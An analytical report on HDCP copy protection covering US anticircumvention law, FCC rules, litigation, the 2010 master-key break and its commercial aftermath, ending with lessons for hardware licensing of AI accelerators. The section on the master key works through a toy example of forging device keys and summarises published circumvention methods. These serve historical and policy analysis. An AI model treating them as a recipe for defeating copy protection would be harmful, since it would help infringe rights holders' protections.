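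Section 1201 does not require anyone to use HDCP. Under subsection (c)(3), manufacturers of electronics and computers need not design their products to respond to any particular protection measure, as long as the products are not circumvention tools. A company can therefore legally sell a monitor that does not support HDCP. If the company put leaked keys in the monitor so that players would accept the device, the company would probably break the law, because the monitor would then decrypt films without permission.

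This matters most to a manufacturer that wants to make compatible products without signing the licence. In many industries it could study a competitor's product and copy how it connects. Section 1201 has an exception for reverse engineering, but only to make computer programs work together. In 2000 a federal court in New York refused to apply the exception to software that decrypted DVDs.

Other countries have similar laws. The European Union's 2001 copyright directive, for example, also bans trade in circumvention devices.

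### A real mandate, for video recorders

Section 1201 does contain one order to manufacturers. Since April 2000, subsection (k) has banned making or importing VHS recorders for the US market unless they respond to automatic gain control copy protection. This system, which Macrovision licensed, disrupts the circuit that adjusts a recorder's signal level, so that a copied tape is unpleasant to watch. Congress set separate conditions for other tape formats, exempting Beta recorders, for example, until sales reached 1,000 in a year.

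In return, Congress limited how film owners and broadcasters could use the system. They could apply it to rented tapes and pay-per-view films but not to ordinary free broadcasts. Copyright law sets no such limit on HDCP.

Congress had also required copy controls in digital audio recorders in 1992. In 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings proposed a much broader mandate, requiring approved copy protection in almost every digital media device. Computer companies, including Intel, opposed the bill, and Congress never passed it. Film owners therefore had to rely on private licences for digital screens.

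### Patents, secrets and contract

According to the FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004), an adopter of HDCP received a licence to Intel's necessary patents and to trade secrets and copyrights that Intel and DCP LLC owned. These rights have different limits:

| Source of protection | Whom it binds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | anyone who makes or sells the invention where the patent is in force | they expire after about twenty years |
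| Trade secrets | people who promised secrecy or obtained the secret improperly | protection ends once the secret is widely known |
| Copyright in the specification | anyone who copies the text | it does not cover the method that the text describes |
| Contract | firms that signed | it does not bind anyone else |
| Section 1201 | anyone who circumvents HDCP or supplies tools for it in the US | it does not reach products that simply leave HDCP out |

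The patents on the original design of 2000 have probably expired, and the 1.x master key has been public since 2010. A manufacturer that never signed the licence could now build a working 1.x television with little risk of liability under patent or trade secret law. Section 1201 would still apply, so HDCP 1.x has come to depend more on the statute as the private rights have weakened.

Contract and statute can also apply to the same conduct. In the 2009 RealNetworks case, the court found that the company had probably broken both its DVD encryption licence and section 1201 by selling software that copied discs. An HDCP licensee that sold a television with a hidden recording function could face the same two claims. The contract caps what the licensee owes DCP LLC for the breach at $8 million, but film owners could still seek damages under the statute.

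### The FCC's rule for cable-ready televisions

In 1996 Congress told the FCC to ensure that people could buy equipment for watching cable television from independent shops and manufacturers, instead of having to rent a box. At the end of 2002, cable companies and television makers agreed on a design for a set that could receive digital cable through a slot for the cable company's security card, without a box. According to a January 2003 FCC notice, the industries' own agreement also called for a DVI connector with HDCP. Panasonic, Philips, Samsung, Sharp, Sony and Toshiba were among the manufacturers involved.

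The FCC adopted most of the agreement in September 2003. Under its labelling rule, 47 CFR 15.123, a manufacturer could not sell a high-definition set as "digital cable ready" unless it had "either a DVI/HDCP or HDMI/HDCP interface". The original text in the Federal Register (2003) phased this in by screen size:

| Screen size of high-definition set | Half of a manufacturer's models | All models |
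|---|---|---|
| 36 inches and above | from July 2004 | from July 2005 |
| 25 to 35 inches | from July 2005 | from July 2006 |
| 13 to 24 inches | no interim stage | from July 2007 |

Sets of lower resolution could use an analogue component connection instead, which needed no keys.

The FCC pointed out that no manufacturer had to use the label, but the rule also applied to similar terms such as "cable compatible" and to any other indication that the set accepted a security card. Anyone who wanted to advertise the card slot on a high-definition set therefore had to include HDCP and, in practice, sign Intel's licence. The rule did not cover interactive two-way sets, computer monitors, or televisions sold without any claim to work with digital cable.

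A companion rule, 47 CFR 76.640, applied to the boxes that cable companies rented out. From July 2005, new high-definition boxes had to have both a DVI or HDMI connector and an IEEE 1394 connector. The rule did not mention HDCP, so a box with an unprotected HDMI connector would have satisfied its wording. Cable companies used HDCP because of their contracts with film owners.

The FCC also limited what cable and satellite companies could do with copy protection. They could not restrict copying of free broadcasts, and they had to allow a first copy of most subscription programmes. They could ban copying of video-on-demand films but had to let viewers pause them for up to 90 minutes. They also could not shut off an output for particular programmes, which would have left some viewers with a blank screen. Glist (2013), in *D.C. Circuit Vacates Plug and Play Order and Encoding Rules*, explained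 that television makers had refused to build in copy protection without such limits. Glist had represented the cable industry's trade body in the case that ended the limits.

### How the cable rules ended

The satellite company DISH, which had no part in the agreement, challenged the limits on copy protection. In *EchoStar Satellite L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2013), Judge Brown held for the court that the FCC had no power to impose them on satellite companies. The FCC had argued that the whole scheme depended on these limits, so the court could not remove them and keep the rest. It vacated the 2003 order "in [its] entirety", along with a later amendment. Glist concluded that the labelling and connector rules were no longer in force either.

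Both rules were still in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, in July 2026. *Labeling of digital cable ready products* contained the requirement for "DVI/HDCP or HDMI/HDCP", and *Support for unidirectional digital cable products on digital cable systems* required a DVI or HDMI connector on cable companies' boxes. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) removed the limits on copy protection from the code because the court had left them with no legal effect, but it kept these two rules.

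Their status is therefore unclear. The FCC amended both in 2011, in a separate order that the court did not review, and made further changes after the ruling. The FCC could argue that the amended text survives. But the requirement for HDCP on televisions came from the 2003 order, so it probably has no force.

The practical effect was small. In 2013 TiVo, which made video recorders that used the cards, asked the FCC to restore the rules, according to CableFAX's *Keep the Card*. The FCC concluded in *Expanding Consumers' Video Navigation Choices; Commercial Availability of Navigation Devices* (2020) that demand for card-based devices in shops "never developed as anticipated". By then, viewers had moved to apps.

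Two comparisons suggest HDCP would have spread without the labelling rule. Manufacturers kept HDCP in their televisions after the court's 2013 ruling. And in Europe, the private "HD ready" label spread HDCP without such a rule. But many of the same companies sold televisions in both markets and may have wanted one design for both, which weakens the European evidence. The American rule could also have helped HDCP get started, even though it was not needed later.

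The number of early licensees fits this view. In early 2004, before the first labelling deadline in July, DCP LLC told the FCC that 85 product manufacturers had signed the licence. The manufacturers knew the rule was coming, but some of them had asked for it.

### Approval for broadcast television

The FCC came closer to a general mandate with its "broadcast flag" rules of November 2003. A broadcaster could mark a digital programme with a signal, the flag, and new receivers would have to stop people from spreading it over the internet. They could generally output a flagged programme at full digital quality only through a protection technology that the FCC had approved.

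In August 2004 the FCC approved HDCP and twelve other technologies. Its criteria included each system's security, effect on viewers, and licence terms and fees. This appears to be the only time a public regulator reviewed the HDCP licence in any detail. DCP LLC took part but questioned whether the FCC had the power to examine licence terms. It also told the FCC that it aimed only to recover its costs through fees.

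The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the broadcast flag in 2005, before it took effect, because the FCC had no authority over what a receiver does with a programme after the broadcast ends.

### Ferguson, Intel's warning and LegendSky

Section 1201 affected HDCP well before anyone sold a device to defeat it. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious weakness in the system but would not publish the details. He often travelled to the United States, and an American lawyer had advised him that he might be prosecuted or sued if he published. His fear was reasonable, because a month earlier the FBI had arrested a Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, in Las Vegas over software that removed the protection from electronic books.

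The statute has an exception for encryption research, but the researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court also considers how the researcher released the results. Ferguson lived outside the United States and had signed nothing with DCP LLC, so no contract could have kept him quiet. He stayed silent, but Crosby and colleagues published their own analysis of HDCP's weaknesses later that year.

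When the 1.x master key appeared online in September 2010, Intel again relied on the law. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, said that Intel and others would pursue legal remedies against anyone who used the key to make a circumvention device. DCP LLC could not withdraw the key, so a lawsuit was its main sanction against manufacturers that had never signed a licence.

DCP LLC and Warner Bros. brought such a case in December 2015 against LegendSky, whose HDFury boxes sat between a player and a screen. They sued in a federal court in New York under section 1201 and the Lanham Act, which covers trade marks and false advertising. They alleged that the boxes stripped HDCP from video, including 4K video, leaving it open to copying.

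LegendSky replied that its boxes did not strip HDCP. They converted video protected by HDCP 2.2 to an older version of HDCP, which DCP LLC's own rules allowed. Owners of early 4K televisions without HDCP 2.2 had an obvious lawful reason to buy the boxes.

Each side had a reasonable argument. HDCP 2.x allows conversion to 1.x, but converting a film marked Type 1 would remove a restriction the film owner had chosen. The leak of the 1.x master key also made a converted film much easier to copy. On the other hand, a box that outputs encrypted video is different from one that outputs unprotected video, and DCP LLC had approved of the older version for years.

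The parties settled in 2016, so the court never decided whether downgrading HDCP counts as circumvention. The case still shows how much DCP LLC needed the statute, because the licence gives neither DCP LLC nor a studio a claim against a firm that has not signed it.

### Does the licence stretch copyright?

Critics object that schemes like HDCP give copyright owners more control than copyright law does. American law lets people do many things with a film without permission, such as reselling a disc or recording a broadcast to watch later. A film owner could try to remove these freedoms in a contract with each customer, but a court can refuse to enforce unfair terms. Burk points out that a technical restriction can have the same effect as such a contract. The viewer of an HDCP-protected film never agrees to anything and has no chance to contest the restriction when a television will not record.

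Some protection systems can carry an instruction that allows one copy, or unlimited copies within the home, but HDCP forbids all copying, whatever the programme. DCP LLC told the FCC that this would not inconvenience viewers, because HDCP covers only the last link to the screen and any permitted recording can happen earlier. That is a fair answer if the player or cable box can record, but if it can't, HDCP blocks the most obvious alternative, which is to record the signal on its way to the screen.

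In 2001, the federal appeals court for New York rejected a similar complaint about DVDs, holding that fair use does not guarantee people the right to copy a film by their preferred method or in its original format. The court suggested that they could record the screen with a camera instead.

Burk had proposed a remedy in a 2003 article, *Anticircumvention Misuse*. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control something that copyright does not cover. In a 1990 case, a software company lost its claim because its licence banned customers from developing competing programs for 99 years. Burk argued that courts should likewise deny the protection of section 1201 to companies that use it to suppress competition.

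In 2004 one appeals court refused to let a maker of garage-door openers use section 1201 against a rival's remote control, because opening a garage door had nothing to do with copyright infringement. Another rejected a printer company's attempt to use the section to block compatible toner cartridges. HDCP would be harder to attack on these grounds, since it protects films and much of the copying it prevents would be unlawful. In 2010, however, a different appeals court declined to require a link to infringement at all.

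These cases matter more for AI accelerators than for HDCP, because a location check on a chip would enforce an export rule rather than protect a creative work. Section 1201 might therefore not cover someone who disabled the check. The chip maker could point to the copyright in its firmware, but the garage-door and printer companies also had copyrighted software and lost. An accelerator licence would probably need a new law to deal with tampering by people who never signed it.

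### Does it restrain competition?

Burk also argues that this kind of protection pushes an industry towards a single technology, with "uniformity and exclusivity in technological design". HDCP illustrates this, because once player licences require it, a better system has almost no value to a television maker unless players support that system too. The 2.x ban on other digital outputs from repeaters strengthens HDCP's position.

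The process that put HDCP on approved lists also favoured companies whose technology was already accepted. Before the FCC adopted the broadcast flag, an industry working group drew up Table A, a list of candidate technologies. DCP LLC argued that HDCP qualified because the licence for DTCP, a home-network system Intel had helped create, already listed HDCP as a permitted output. The film studios supported both systems. Philips objected to both and proposed its own Open Copy Protection System, which the studios did not agree to include.

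The FCC was more open than the studios. It approved a TiVo system that the studios' trade body did not support, and another that Philips and Hewlett-Packard had developed for recordable DVDs. A regulator with authority over the list could therefore have reduced the studios' control over which technologies succeeded. After the 2005 ruling, that control returned to private licences.

The adopters' promise not to sue over HDCP patents is another possible restraint, because it reduces the reward for improving the system. But it also protects small manufacturers from lawsuits by large ones. Without it, every patent owner could demand a royalty, and a television maker might pay far more in total than it now pays for the licence.

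DCP LLC's prices are weak evidence of harm to competition. The annual fee for adopters has not risen since 2004, so inflation has cut its real cost substantially. An order of HDCP 2.x keys now costs about three times the $1,000 to $5,000 charged for an order of keys in 2004, but even that is trivial for a large manufacturer. If the scheme does harm competition, it probably does so by keeping out products and rival systems. No court seems to have found that the HDCP licence breaks competition law or amounts to misuse.

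The best defence of the licence is that it solves a coordination problem. A manufacturer that adds copy protection alone bears the cost and may annoy its customers, while film owners gain little because people can buy an unprotected brand. Film owners may also hold back their best films until most devices are protected. A common licence lets each manufacturer accept the restriction knowing that its main competitors have accepted it too.

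The cable agreement shows how hard this can be to arrange. Cable companies would accept the limits that television makers wanted only if their satellite competitors had to follow them too. The FCC resolved this by imposing the limits on everyone. But the satellite companies complained that the two industries had left them out of the negotiations and then agreed to a deal that depended on binding them.

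Judge Brown saw a danger in letting a regulator impose whatever a private agreement required. She asked whether the cable companies could then have demanded a limit on the number of high-definition channels that satellite companies offered. The same question would arise if the largest AI chip makers wrote the terms of an agreement and a government imposed them on the rest. DISH needed almost ten years to get the cable rules overturned, and when it succeeded, the companies that had agreed to them lost the whole bargain.

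## What survived after HDCP's cryptography was broken?

In September 2010 someone posted the master key for HDCP 1.x online, and anyone with enough technical skill could then make keys that 1.x devices accepted. But manufacturers kept signing the licence and paying for keys. Nobody seems to have published a similar break of version 2.2, which protects 4K video, but pirates appear to have copied at least one 4K programme from an HDMI cable.

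### Why forty devices are enough

Every HDCP 1.x device's keys are sums of columns from the same secret matrix, so adding or subtracting two devices' keys gives the right keys for the sum or difference of their identifiers. An attacker can use this to make keys for an identifier that DCP LLC never issued.

Take the small example again, with four-digit identifiers and arithmetic modulo 16. Suppose an attacker opens three devices and reads out their keys:

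| Identifier | Keys |
|---|---|
| 1001 | (8, 11, 11, 7) |
| 0110 | (9, 9, 14, 13) |
| 1010 | (5, 15, 8, 14) |

Digit by digit, 1001 plus 0110 minus 1010 is 0101, which is a valid identifier because it has two ones. The same calculation on the keys gives (12, 5, 17, 6), or (12, 5, 1, 6) modulo 16.

These forged keys work with device A, which has the identifier 1100 and the keys (10, 8, 10, 9). A adds its second and fourth keys, 8 + 9 = 17, and gets 1. The forgery adds its first and second keys, 12 + 5 = 17, and also gets 1, so the handshake succeeds even though the attacker has never seen the matrix.

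If the attacker also opens A, 1001 plus 0110 minus 1100 gives the identifier 0011, with the keys (7, 12, 15, 11). Only six four-digit identifiers have two ones, so the attacker now has keys for all of them after opening four devices.

Crosby and colleagues showed in 2001 that forty sets of keys are enough to recover the matrix in the full-size system, provided that every other identifier is some combination of the forty. When they picked identifiers at random, this was true 29.5% of the time with forty, 94% with 44 and 99.9% with 50. HDCP devices give out their identifiers freely, so an attacker can check that a set of devices will work before opening any of them. A desktop computer can then recover the matrix from their keys in seconds.

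The computer scientist Edward Felten explained the attack using four imaginary devices in *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (Princeton CITP, 2006). His first version didn't work because one of the four equations repeated information from the other three. A reader pointed this out and then posted a demonstration program that recovered the matrix.

Crosby and colleagues wrote that an attacker could get the forty sets of keys by opening forty devices, taking apart forty pieces of HDCP software, or signing the licence. At the time, a licensee could buy 10,000 sets for $16,000, so DCP LLC was in effect selling each licensee enough information to work out the HDCP master key. A reader of Felten's post added that DCP LLC could trace a licensee's own keys if they were published, so a dishonest licensee could calculate forty new sets and publish those instead.

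The 2001 paper recommended replacing the design with standard cryptography, which the researchers thought would fit in under 30,000 logic gates, three times the limit HDCP's designers had set. The film industry carried on with HDCP, and five years later, in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, Felten could find no sign that the paper had changed its plans. He thought the secret numbers were "virtually certain" to be published within a few years.

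### The master key appears

In mid-September 2010 an anonymous user of Pastebin, a text-sharing site, posted HDCP's master key matrix with instructions for deriving player and display keys from it. Intel confirmed on 16 September that the matrix was genuine. Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms* (2015) reports that Intel had derived device keys from the posted numbers and found that they worked with keys from its own system.

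The HDCP master key was probably reverse-engineered, although people usually call its release a leak. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reported that Intel was still investigating how anyone had got the key. MetaFilter's *HDCP master key is valid, encryption is now "only token protection"* mentioned a researcher who suspected reverse engineering, since manufacturers never receive the master key and only a few people at the licensing authority knew it. In the description of *The master key*, a 2024 talk at the German hacker conference 38C3, the speakers said they had derived the key in 2010 using public sources and some fairly cheap hardware, then posted it themselves.

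Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York also showed that outsiders could calculate the master key. In January 2011 they announced that they had done so with keys extracted from 41 monitors. They used ordinary hardware and did not visibly damage the monitors. One of the researchers had helped write the 2001 paper.

### What the key did to each function

The master key defeated all three of HDCP 1.x's functions:

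| Function | HDCP 1.x since September 2010 |
|---|---|
| Encryption | anyone who records a handshake can calculate the devices' keys and decrypt the video |
| Proof of licensing | anyone can make keys that genuine devices accept |
| Revocation | anyone whose identifier DCP LLC blocks can switch to a new one |

Cablefax made the point about revocation at the time. DCP LLC could not solve the problem by blocking identifiers in bulk. A list of all 138 billion possible identifiers, at five bytes each, would take up about 690 gigabytes, many times the capacity of a Blu-ray disc, and would also block every genuine 1.x television. Blocking only the identifiers that DCP LLC had never issued would not help much either, because a pirate could copy a real television's identifier and calculate its keys.

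DCP LLC also could not simply replace HDCP 1.x. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer, told Cablefax that set-top boxes would have to support the broken version for as long as people kept their existing televisions. Even if a new television supported a better system, an attacker could trick the box into using the old one.

Version 2.x avoided the mathematical weakness but had others. The cryptographer Matthew Green analysed version 2.1 in Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) and found flaws, including one that could expose a secret that protected the video. DCP LLC fixed this in version 2.2 by changing the handshake. DCP LLC also let film owners keep their best material off 2.0 and 2.1 devices as well as 1.x ones, which answers Kocher's objection for films that carry the restriction. Ordinary high-definition films often don't, so the broken system still protects many of them.

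### Devices that remove HDCP

Intel first argued that the master key was hard to use. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop told Fox News that someone would have to make a chip and build it into a device, which would be "a lot of work and a lot of expense". By contrast, the hackers who broke DVD encryption in 1999 wrote a small program that anyone could download. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* quoted a similar assessment from *Wired* that the danger to Hollywood came from disreputable hardware makers rather than a downloadable program.

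Intel was right that using the key required hardware but overestimated the cost. In 2011 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany defeated HDCP with a board that cost about $267, according to Audioholics' *HDCP Master Key Cracked with $267 Custom Board*. They used a chip that can be programmed after purchase, so they did not have to manufacture a new one.

The same year, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang designed a device that used the master key to add text or pictures to encrypted high-definition video in real time, without decrypting the video. He announced on his blog, bunnie studios, that it was on sale at Adafruit, an American electronics shop. In his abstract for 28C3, the 2011 edition of the same hacker conference, Huang argued that a useful product of this kind made it harder to treat the key as a circumvention tool.

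Devices that remove HDCP are also easy to find. DCP LLC has counted more than 4,000 listings taken off websites, which suggests a substantial open trade, although the figure includes other unauthorised devices and does not measure sales.

Many devices that strip HDCP probably don't need the master key. A manufacturer can buy a licensed receiver chip, use it to decrypt the video normally, and send the picture out unprotected, which the player can't detect. This method would work on version 2.2 even if its cryptography had no flaws.

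Some products evaded HDCP before 2010. Cablefax mentioned earlier devices that removed it but produced a lower-quality analogue picture. In 2006 Samsung was sued over a DVD player whose protections customers could easily switch off, and one reader of Felten's blog thought HDCP was the protection at issue. Publishing the key therefore made less difference to determined buyers than the headlines suggested.

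### Did piracy increase?

There seems to be no public estimate of how many pirated films are copied from HDMI connections. The best-known case dates from August 2015, when a 4K episode of *Breaking Bad*, apparently from Netflix, appeared on file-sharing sites. Information in the file indicated that someone had captured it from an HDMI connection, which would have required removing HDCP 2.2. This is evidence of one successful copy, but it doesn't show whether the pirate broke the encryption or just used a converter.

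Pirates could more easily copy ordinary Blu-ray films from the disc, in compressed form, with software that was already free in 2010. Capturing a film from the cable meant recording an enormous stream of video and compressing it again. M+E Daily's *Implications of Reported HDCP Encryption Crack*, from an entertainment trade body, cited an unnamed intellectual property lawyer who said the break had "no commercial meaning" for this reason.

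This argument also implies that HDCP prevented little piracy of those films while it was still secure, because pirates who didn't need the cable after the key came out hadn't needed it before. HDCP matters more when the protection on the disc or stream holds and the cable is the easiest place left to copy from. That may have been true of Netflix's 4K programmes in 2015, when version 2.2 seems to have failed to stop a copy from being made.

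### Manufacturers kept signing

Intel expected its licensees to stay. Waldrop said that the HDCP ecosystem would remain intact, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, and TechSpot quoted the company's statement that "several hundred licensees" would go on using it. Felten, a critic, predicted the same thing in the week the key appeared. The available counts, though patchy, fit the prediction:

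| Date | HDCP licensees | HDMI adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 | 85 product manufacturers | |
| July 2006 | | about 435 |
| 2010 | "several hundred" | over 1,000 |
| End of 2015 or start of 2016 | over 550, including resellers and content owners | over 1,700 |
| September 2020 | a little over 800 device makers | |

The HDMI figures come from HDTV Magazine (2006), HDMI Licensing's *HDMI® Adopter Base Exceeds 1,000 Members* (2010) and HDMI Licensing (2016). They are weaker evidence than the HDCP counts, because a company can make HDMI products without HDCP.

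The number of devices grew even faster. In *Content Protection for Digital Display Interfaces*, DCP LLC president Balogh (2023) counted over a billion HDMI connections with HDCP. The slides list HDCP 1.3 as the current version, so the count must predate July 2009 despite the later date on the file. By January 2016 there were nearly 5 billion HDMI products of all kinds.

Factories in China don't seem to have dropped the licence in large numbers, although some commentators had expected them to do so and undercut everyone else. China and Taiwan accounted for 52% of HDMI adopters in 2010, so a mass exit there should have been visible. A factory that supplies well-known brands, or sells through American shops, would risk losing those customers to save a few cents per television.

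These numbers don't prove the licence could have survived on its own, because from 2013 manufacturers of 4K equipment needed keys for version 2.2, which nobody could calculate from the published matrix. The best test is the period from September 2010 until 2013, when the main version in use was broken and its replacement had not reached HDMI. There is no separate count of new HDCP licences for those years, but no large manufacturer is reported to have given up its licence.

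In July 2026, DCP LLC still offered a licence for HDCP 1.x and sold 1.x keys, whose price it had raised in March 2024. A manufacturer could calculate equally good keys from the public matrix for free, so manufacturers that pay must be paying for something else, most likely permission to use HDCP and protection from a lawsuit under section 1201.

Software companies kept adding HDCP too. In 2017 a member of Google's ChromeOS team submitted code to support it in Intel's Linux display driver, according to Slashdot's *Why Linux HDCP Isn't the End of the World*. The code does nothing unless a program enables it.

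### Was security the purpose?

Four years before the master key appeared, Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *HDCP* that the encryption existed as "a hook on which to hang lawsuits". A company could legally make a converter that ignored the studios' wishes if the signal was unencrypted, but encryption, however weak, might make the same converter an illegal circumvention tool. Fred von Lohmann, then a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, added in the comments that a "do not copy" signal wouldn't have been enough, because section 1201 lets manufacturers ignore such signals. He also predicted that the licence would go on restricting devices long after someone broke HDCP.

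Felten considered the more innocent explanation, that HDCP was a speed bump to slow pirates down, but rejected it because of the timing. In 2006 nobody could affordably record uncompressed high-definition video, so HDCP had little piracy to slow. Felten expected the master key to be public by the time such recording became affordable, which is roughly what happened.

The film owners' case for HDCP is that it only had to stop ordinary customers, not experts, from making copies. Intel seems to have defended HDCP this way as early as 2001, though the evidence is thin (a reader's comment on Slashdot). A Disney executive, Bob Lambert, told HDTV Magazine in 2006 that HDMI and HDCP together had "played an important role in enabling the transition to digital TV". By that measure, HDCP succeeded if it made studios willing to release their films, whether or not experts could break it.

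HDCP still meets the lower standard in one respect, because a customer who connects an ordinary video recorder to a Blu-ray player can't copy the film. Since 2010, recorder makers have been able to get round the 1.x encryption, but they choose not to because of the licence and the law. A barrier to casual copying also protects a film much less once one skilled person has put a copy online, since everyone else can download that copy instead.

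Felten's theory does not easily explain version 2.x. If HDCP had been only a legal hook, DCP LLC could have kept the cheap original. Instead it adopted standard cryptography two years before the master key became public, and later required hardware roots of trust, while film owners insisted on version 2.2 for 4K. DCP LLC and the film owners evidently wanted some real security once it became affordable. One of Felten's readers, who had worked on several failed security systems, suggested that version 1.x was weak because managers had cut the chip's budget without understanding how that would affect the encryption.

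Felten's later description of HDCP as mainly a tool for shaping the electronics market holds up better than the claim about lawsuits. After September 2010, the 1.x system no longer protected against a competent attacker, but the market changed little.

### What it cost viewers

HDCP affects paying customers but not people who download pirated films, and Felten thought its main practical effect was to give customers' equipment "one more way" to fail. Nobody seems to have published a measure of how often this happens, so the evidence is mostly complaints. One commenter on his 2010 post waited 30 seconds for the handshake every time a monitor woke up. Another reader, in 2006, had bought a 24-inch screen for high-definition television, but the cable box showed only a message that the screen didn't support encryption.

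The industry knew that compatibility was a problem. Balogh's slides describe week-long events, held twice a year, at which companies connected their products to each other to see whether they worked together, with a separate set of tests for HDCP.

Every device in a chain has to be compliant and pass authentication (Evain, *HDCP*, 2007), so each extra device adds another chance of failure. A home-cinema receiver has to take part because it must decrypt the signal to get at the sound (Connected Magazine, *HDCP… how is this still a thing?*). Some players can handle only a limited number of displays at once, which is a problem for bars and offices with many screens.

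HDCP can also block material that nobody wants to protect. Some Apple laptops have turned it on automatically whenever they detected a compatible screen. If a lecturer connected one of these laptops to a video-conferencing system, the system might not transmit the lecturer's own slides.

Some owners of early 4K televisions without version 2.2 had to do more than replace the television. A home-cinema receiver between a new player and the new television also blocked the 4K picture if it lacked version 2.2. The owner then had to replace a working receiver, connect the player directly to the television, or buy a converter like LegendSky's.

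### Adoption without security

HDCP was adopted almost universally, but the evidence that it provided strong security is poor. The 1.x design was weak from the start, and experts described the flaw in print in 2001. Manufacturers still put it into more than a billion connections because film owners and disc licences required HDCP by name, rather than a particular level of resistance to attack. Version 2.2 is much stronger on paper, but its spread isn't evidence of its strength, because the same requirements would have spread a weaker system just as well.

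This may have been acceptable for films, since a studio can still make money when some copies are pirated. Governments trying to control AI accelerators could tolerate less failure, because the buyers they worried about would be states and well-funded companies. Those buyers could afford to open far more than forty chips, and one forged set of credentials might cover a whole data centre. Even if every vendor signed the licence, it would not protect against this unless the hardware was also secure.

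## What could a licence for AI accelerators withhold?

A licence for AI accelerators would need to offer chip makers or their customers something that the licensor could refuse to everyone else. The closest equivalent of a studio's films is the weights of a leading AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Its owner can encrypt the weights and give the key only to chips whose makers have signed the licence. A licensor might also withhold fast links between chips, design software, manufacturing, memory or the orders of large cloud firms. Some of these would put more pressure on a chip maker than weights would, but the companies that control them have less reason to turn customers away.

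### What the licence might require

The simplest proposal is to check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the round trip. As in HDCP 2.x, a fast reply rules out a distant device. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended this method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It found that the checks would produce leads on smugglers at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. CSET also wanted a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. DCP LLC belongs to a chip maker, so it would be a poor model for that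 role.

Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, has not said publicly that it could build location checks, but it seems more confident in private. Congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia's trade association had called such requirements "potentially infeasible" in March.

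Another proposal would let a chip run only approved firmware, the built-in software that controls it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a security module that stops a data-centre chip from operating unless its firmware is genuine and up to date. The module could also require an operating licence, a digital permit that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the permit could contain the chip's identity and an expiry date, with a regulator's signature to prevent forgery. The regulator could refuse to renew the permit unless the chip reported its location or activity.

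Some existing chips could probably do a basic version of this. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that makers could add it within a year to chips that already verify their firmware, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, appears to have all three features. An attacker with the chip in hand might still defeat the system, but would need expensive equipment and might struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. CNAS thought leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough to withstand hostile users.

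Governments also want to know about the large clusters of chips that train leading models. The H100 already counts its calculations and the data it exchanges with other chips, according to a RAND study summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Extra circuitry could hold those counts below a maximum set by a licence. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a determined cheat could probably falsify them. Two cruder methods are to limit how fast a chip can exchange data with others and to sell chips only in fixed sets. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* lists both among the features that could qualify a chip for easier export terms.

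Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The second processor could certify that a company had trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also stop the accelerator if the owner failed to install regular firmware updates, for example every three months. Petrie and colleagues accept that a version secure against governments could take several years to develop.

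### Permits for chips and contracts with makers

In these proposals, a "licence" usually means permission for one chip to run, whereas the HDCP licence is a contract with the company that makes the chip. A regulator cannot issue per-chip permits until someone has persuaded the makers to build chips that check for them.

In most of the proposals, governments would persuade the vendors. CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise chip designers access to export markets if they added particular security features. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the countries where the most advanced chips are made require such features as a condition of production. Foster has proposed "collaborative GPU licensing" as one of three things Congress could do now (Foster, in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*).

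*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) comes closest to a private scheme, because it says that AI developers as well as governments might set up licensing for chips. But the licences it describes are operating permits, not a contract that rival makers would sign.

Several authors have compared hardware governance with digital rights management (DRM), meaning technical limits on what customers can do with films, music and software. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) called the two "conceptually very similar". *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the H100's protection of weights as a form of DRM for AI models. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article, uses DRM as a warning, arguing that it tied customers to particular suppliers and concentrated markets. Nobody seems to have compared hardware governance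 with HDCP itself, or published a case for or against a similar contract between accelerator makers.

### Encrypted weights

OpenAI has asked for much of the technology that such a contract would need. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for accelerators that could prove they were genuine and unmodified. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip, and only authorised parties' GPUs could decrypt them.

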